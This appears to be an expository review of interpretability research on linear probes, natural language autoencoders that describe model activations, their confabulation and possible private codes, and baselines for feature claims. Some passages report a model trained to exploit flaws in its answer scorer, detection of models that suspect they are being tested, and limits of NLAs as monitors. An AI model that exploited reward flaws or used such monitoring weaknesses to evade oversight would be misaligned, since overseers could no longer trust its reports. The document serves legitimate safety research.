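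Suppose a linear readout computes a feature from activations h as w·h. In every context, the result depends only on the component of h along w, so adding any vector v with w·v = 0 leaves it unchanged. "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" can therefore produce very different activations, but their components along w must match if the readout has to give the same value for both.

To test the role of the readout, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy on new problems, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. In other runs, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, as ordinary transformers often do, and the linear probe succeeded. Evidently, a transformer with a nonlinear readout can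 learn linear structure but does not need to.

The theorem assumes that a linear readout can recover the feature and then derives the form the feature must take, so it explains less than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't establish which features the model reads linearly. The feed-forward layers inside a transformer are nonlinear networks, like the replacement output layer, so they could use features that no linear probe can find.

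The theorem also doesn't cover a feature that no later part of the network uses. If a linear probe can decode such a feature, the better explanation may be the one that Heap and colleagues give for random networks. If a linear probe w decodes a property from the inputs to an invertible matrix W, then the probe (Wᵀ)⁻¹w decodes the same property from the outputs, even if W is random.

### Descriptions in words

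A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text, so nobody has to label a set of directions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models and for open models.

An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

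‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but gradients can't pass through the choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Without preparation, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. The main training then penalized the verbalizer for straying far from the style of these summaries. The finished Claude NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, up from 30 to 40 per cent after the preparatory stage.

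Several results suggest that the descriptions contain real information. Other language models used them to answer questions about the original text and the model's behaviour, and accuracy generally rose during training. On one test, however, it rose only from 83 to 86 per cent. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so the two parts did not seem to be relying on a hidden code.

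The descriptions also led to discoveries that the researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They searched the data and found such examples.

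In another test, the researchers edited a description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. A system prompt had offered a reward for even numbers, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. When they replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and added the resulting change to the activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. Similar edits to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

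Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such edits affect the model but question whether this shows that the original description correctly identified a belief. The added vector may work like a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty, in which case the result would show only that the model responds to the content of the edit.

They raise a similar objection to the evidence that NLAs detect when a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions mentioning tests or evaluations more often in evaluation transcripts than in ordinary use, and less often after they made the evaluations more realistic. This is good evidence that the activations differ between the two situations. The difference could reflect a belief about being tested, but a feature for artificial-looking prompts would produce the same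 pattern.

The verbalizer may also add information that was not in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. AI agents with access to an NLA found the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any training data. But the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so it had already learned about the flaws and could have supplied some of the answer itself. The NLA is no less useful for finding the problem, but we can be less confident that the activation contained everything in the description.

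### Why a false description can reconstruct an activation

Suppose a verbalizer writes "dog" for activations from texts about dogs and "cat" for those from texts about cats. If we swap the two words in its output and train the reconstructor on the same swap, reconstruction is just as good, but the descriptions are wrong. The reconstruction loss doesn't constrain whether the text is true, so any truthfulness has to come from the preparatory training, the style penalty or the way language models already use words.

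*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that tested how much the preparatory stage matters. Researchers trained two NLAs for the model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from statements that Claude had deliberately made false. The second NLA ended up explaining 68 per cent of the variance, against 70 per cent for the first, although a language model judged 99.3 per cent of the second NLA's statements implausible.

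Training did not make the normal NLA more accurate either. The share of its statements that were plausible fell from 21 per cent after the preparatory stage to 7.6 per cent at the end. One possible explanation is that both NLAs usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, which carried much of the necessary information. An NLA prepared only on the paragraph about the last token explained 67 per cent of the variance.

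The main training removes some things that don't help reconstruction. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the verbalizer stopped repeating it within 100 training steps. A constant sentence takes up space without helping to distinguish activations, but a false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor as much as a true one.

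Lek and colleagues checked, against the source text, statements from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. For each NLA, the text contradicted or did not support more than 75 per cent of the statements. This figure somewhat overstates the error rate, because a statement about what the model expects next could describe the activation correctly without support in the text. Despite the unsupported statements, another model given only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

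They also retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported statements and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false statements in the Claude NLAs. The difference may come from the models or the judges, but neither result suggests that further training of this kind makes the statements more accurate.

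Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to give a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description correctly identifies it as horizontal. Left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the description doesn't reduce the expected error of the best guess, and training doesn't reward the verbalizer for including it. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If that copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" helps the reconstructor choose between them. In Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted statements from 77.8 to 60.8 per cent, with about the same usefulness.

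*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it correctly. The test used the autoencoder's own reconstructor to select which of several descriptions best fitted an activation. The reconstructor selected the right description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it selected the right one only 60.2 per cent of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is barely distinguishable from guessing.

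A weakness of the second test is that Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's original description as true, although the findings of Lek and colleagues suggest that many of its other claims were false. The comparison still shows that adding a false claim often does not change the fit, which is a serious problem for using the reconstruction score to check individual statements.

### Gist, private codes and a different remedy

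Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined individual claims in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. If r(z) is the reconstruction score of a description z, and z′ is the same description with one claim changed to a false alternative, the effect of the claim is

r(z) − r(z′)

A claim counts as grounded if this drop exceeds a small threshold, and only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims met this standard. The descriptions scored well because of their general gist. Paraphrasing them did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding the content words ruined it.

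The 2 per cent figure is a lower bound, since the test also missed most cases in which Dingeto knew that the activation encoded a topic. But probes also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as the gist. Many of the details may not be in the activations, in which case a verbalizer that has learned to write detailed paragraphs has to get them from somewhere else.

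Dingeto also trained small NLAs on stories and market scenes built from templates, so the true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false words reliably helped reconstruction. An independently trained reconstructor could not use these codes, and the share of claims in those parts of the description that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. Neither Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nor Denamganaï found such codes in the larger NLAs they tested, so the codes may be a greater danger in small systems with little variety in their text.

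When Dingeto continued training a model, the performance of probes fitted to the earlier version fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, although a linear map could repair them, as in Duan's tests. Dingeto then trained the model to make its activations resemble their own reconstructions. This erased information that probes had been able to read, because the easiest way to match an incomplete reconstruction is to discard whatever the reconstruction lacks.

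The proposed remedy, called RECAP, trains the model to keep chosen content readable. Small linear predictors read the activations during training, and their loss is added to the ordinary one:

total loss = next-token loss + w × predictor loss

The weight w controls how strongly training protects the chosen features, which are then no longer unconstrained.

In Pythia-160M, the method made it easier to decode which of 64 chosen words had appeared in the preceding text, with new probes reaching AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a control model. The next-token loss rose by about 0.01, too little to distinguish from zero, but protecting 512 words raised it by 0.14 to 0.20. A newly trained verbalizer named words that were in the text 44 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the control. Even after this training, the probes were much more reliable than the verbalizer.

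The protection did not extend to words outside the chosen set, which were no easier to monitor than in the control model. Without the extra loss, the chosen content became less readable within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Changing the protected activations barely affected the model's behaviour, so the method can keep a feature accurate without making it useful to the model. The choice of target also matters. When Dingeto first tried 512 words, the predictors achieved a low loss by almost always predicting "absent", and new probes could not decode the content. It became decodable only after Dingeto gave rare words more weight.

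### Baselines for a feature claim

Suppose an SAE trained on a language model has a feature labelled "harmful requests". To test whether structure inherited from the text explains the feature, researchers can train the same kind of SAE on a randomised copy of the model and look for a feature that does equally well on the same examples. The copy should keep the size of the trained weights, because Heap and colleagues found that models randomised this way resembled the trained ones more closely than models with their original starting weights did, which makes them a harder baseline. If a random model's feature for the word "bomb" scores as well as the supposed feature for harm, the examples are too easy to show that the original feature detects harm.

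Random directions address a different problem, which is that a search through enough features will find a good match by luck. If 73,728 features, the number in the Gemma SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, were independent of one another and of the concept, the best of them would typically still have a correlation of about 0.4 with the concept over 100 examples, and about 0.14 over 1,000. The baseline should therefore be the best of an equally large set of random directions, and researchers should choose the best match on one set of examples and test it on another.

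Training a second SAE with a different seed tests whether the label depends on how the first one happened to divide the activations. If no single feature in the new SAE matches, several together may still separate harmful from harmless requests. The information then persists across seeds, although the SAEs divide it into features differently. Any feature that does recur still needs a sensitivity test, since both versions could fail to activate on the same harmful requests.

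Testing a reading tool where the correct answer is known checks the tool itself, but success means less if the test is easier than the real case. This was true of tests of TopK SAEs in which all features were equally common. Games such as Othello provide a more realistic test, and interventions can then show whether the model uses what the tool found.

Researchers can partly check an NLA against the original text by testing whether the verbalizer prefers a true statement about the text to an equally detailed false one. They have no comparable ground truth for what a model believes or plans. Good results on statements about the text would therefore only indirectly support statements about beliefs and plans, the ones auditors most want to read.
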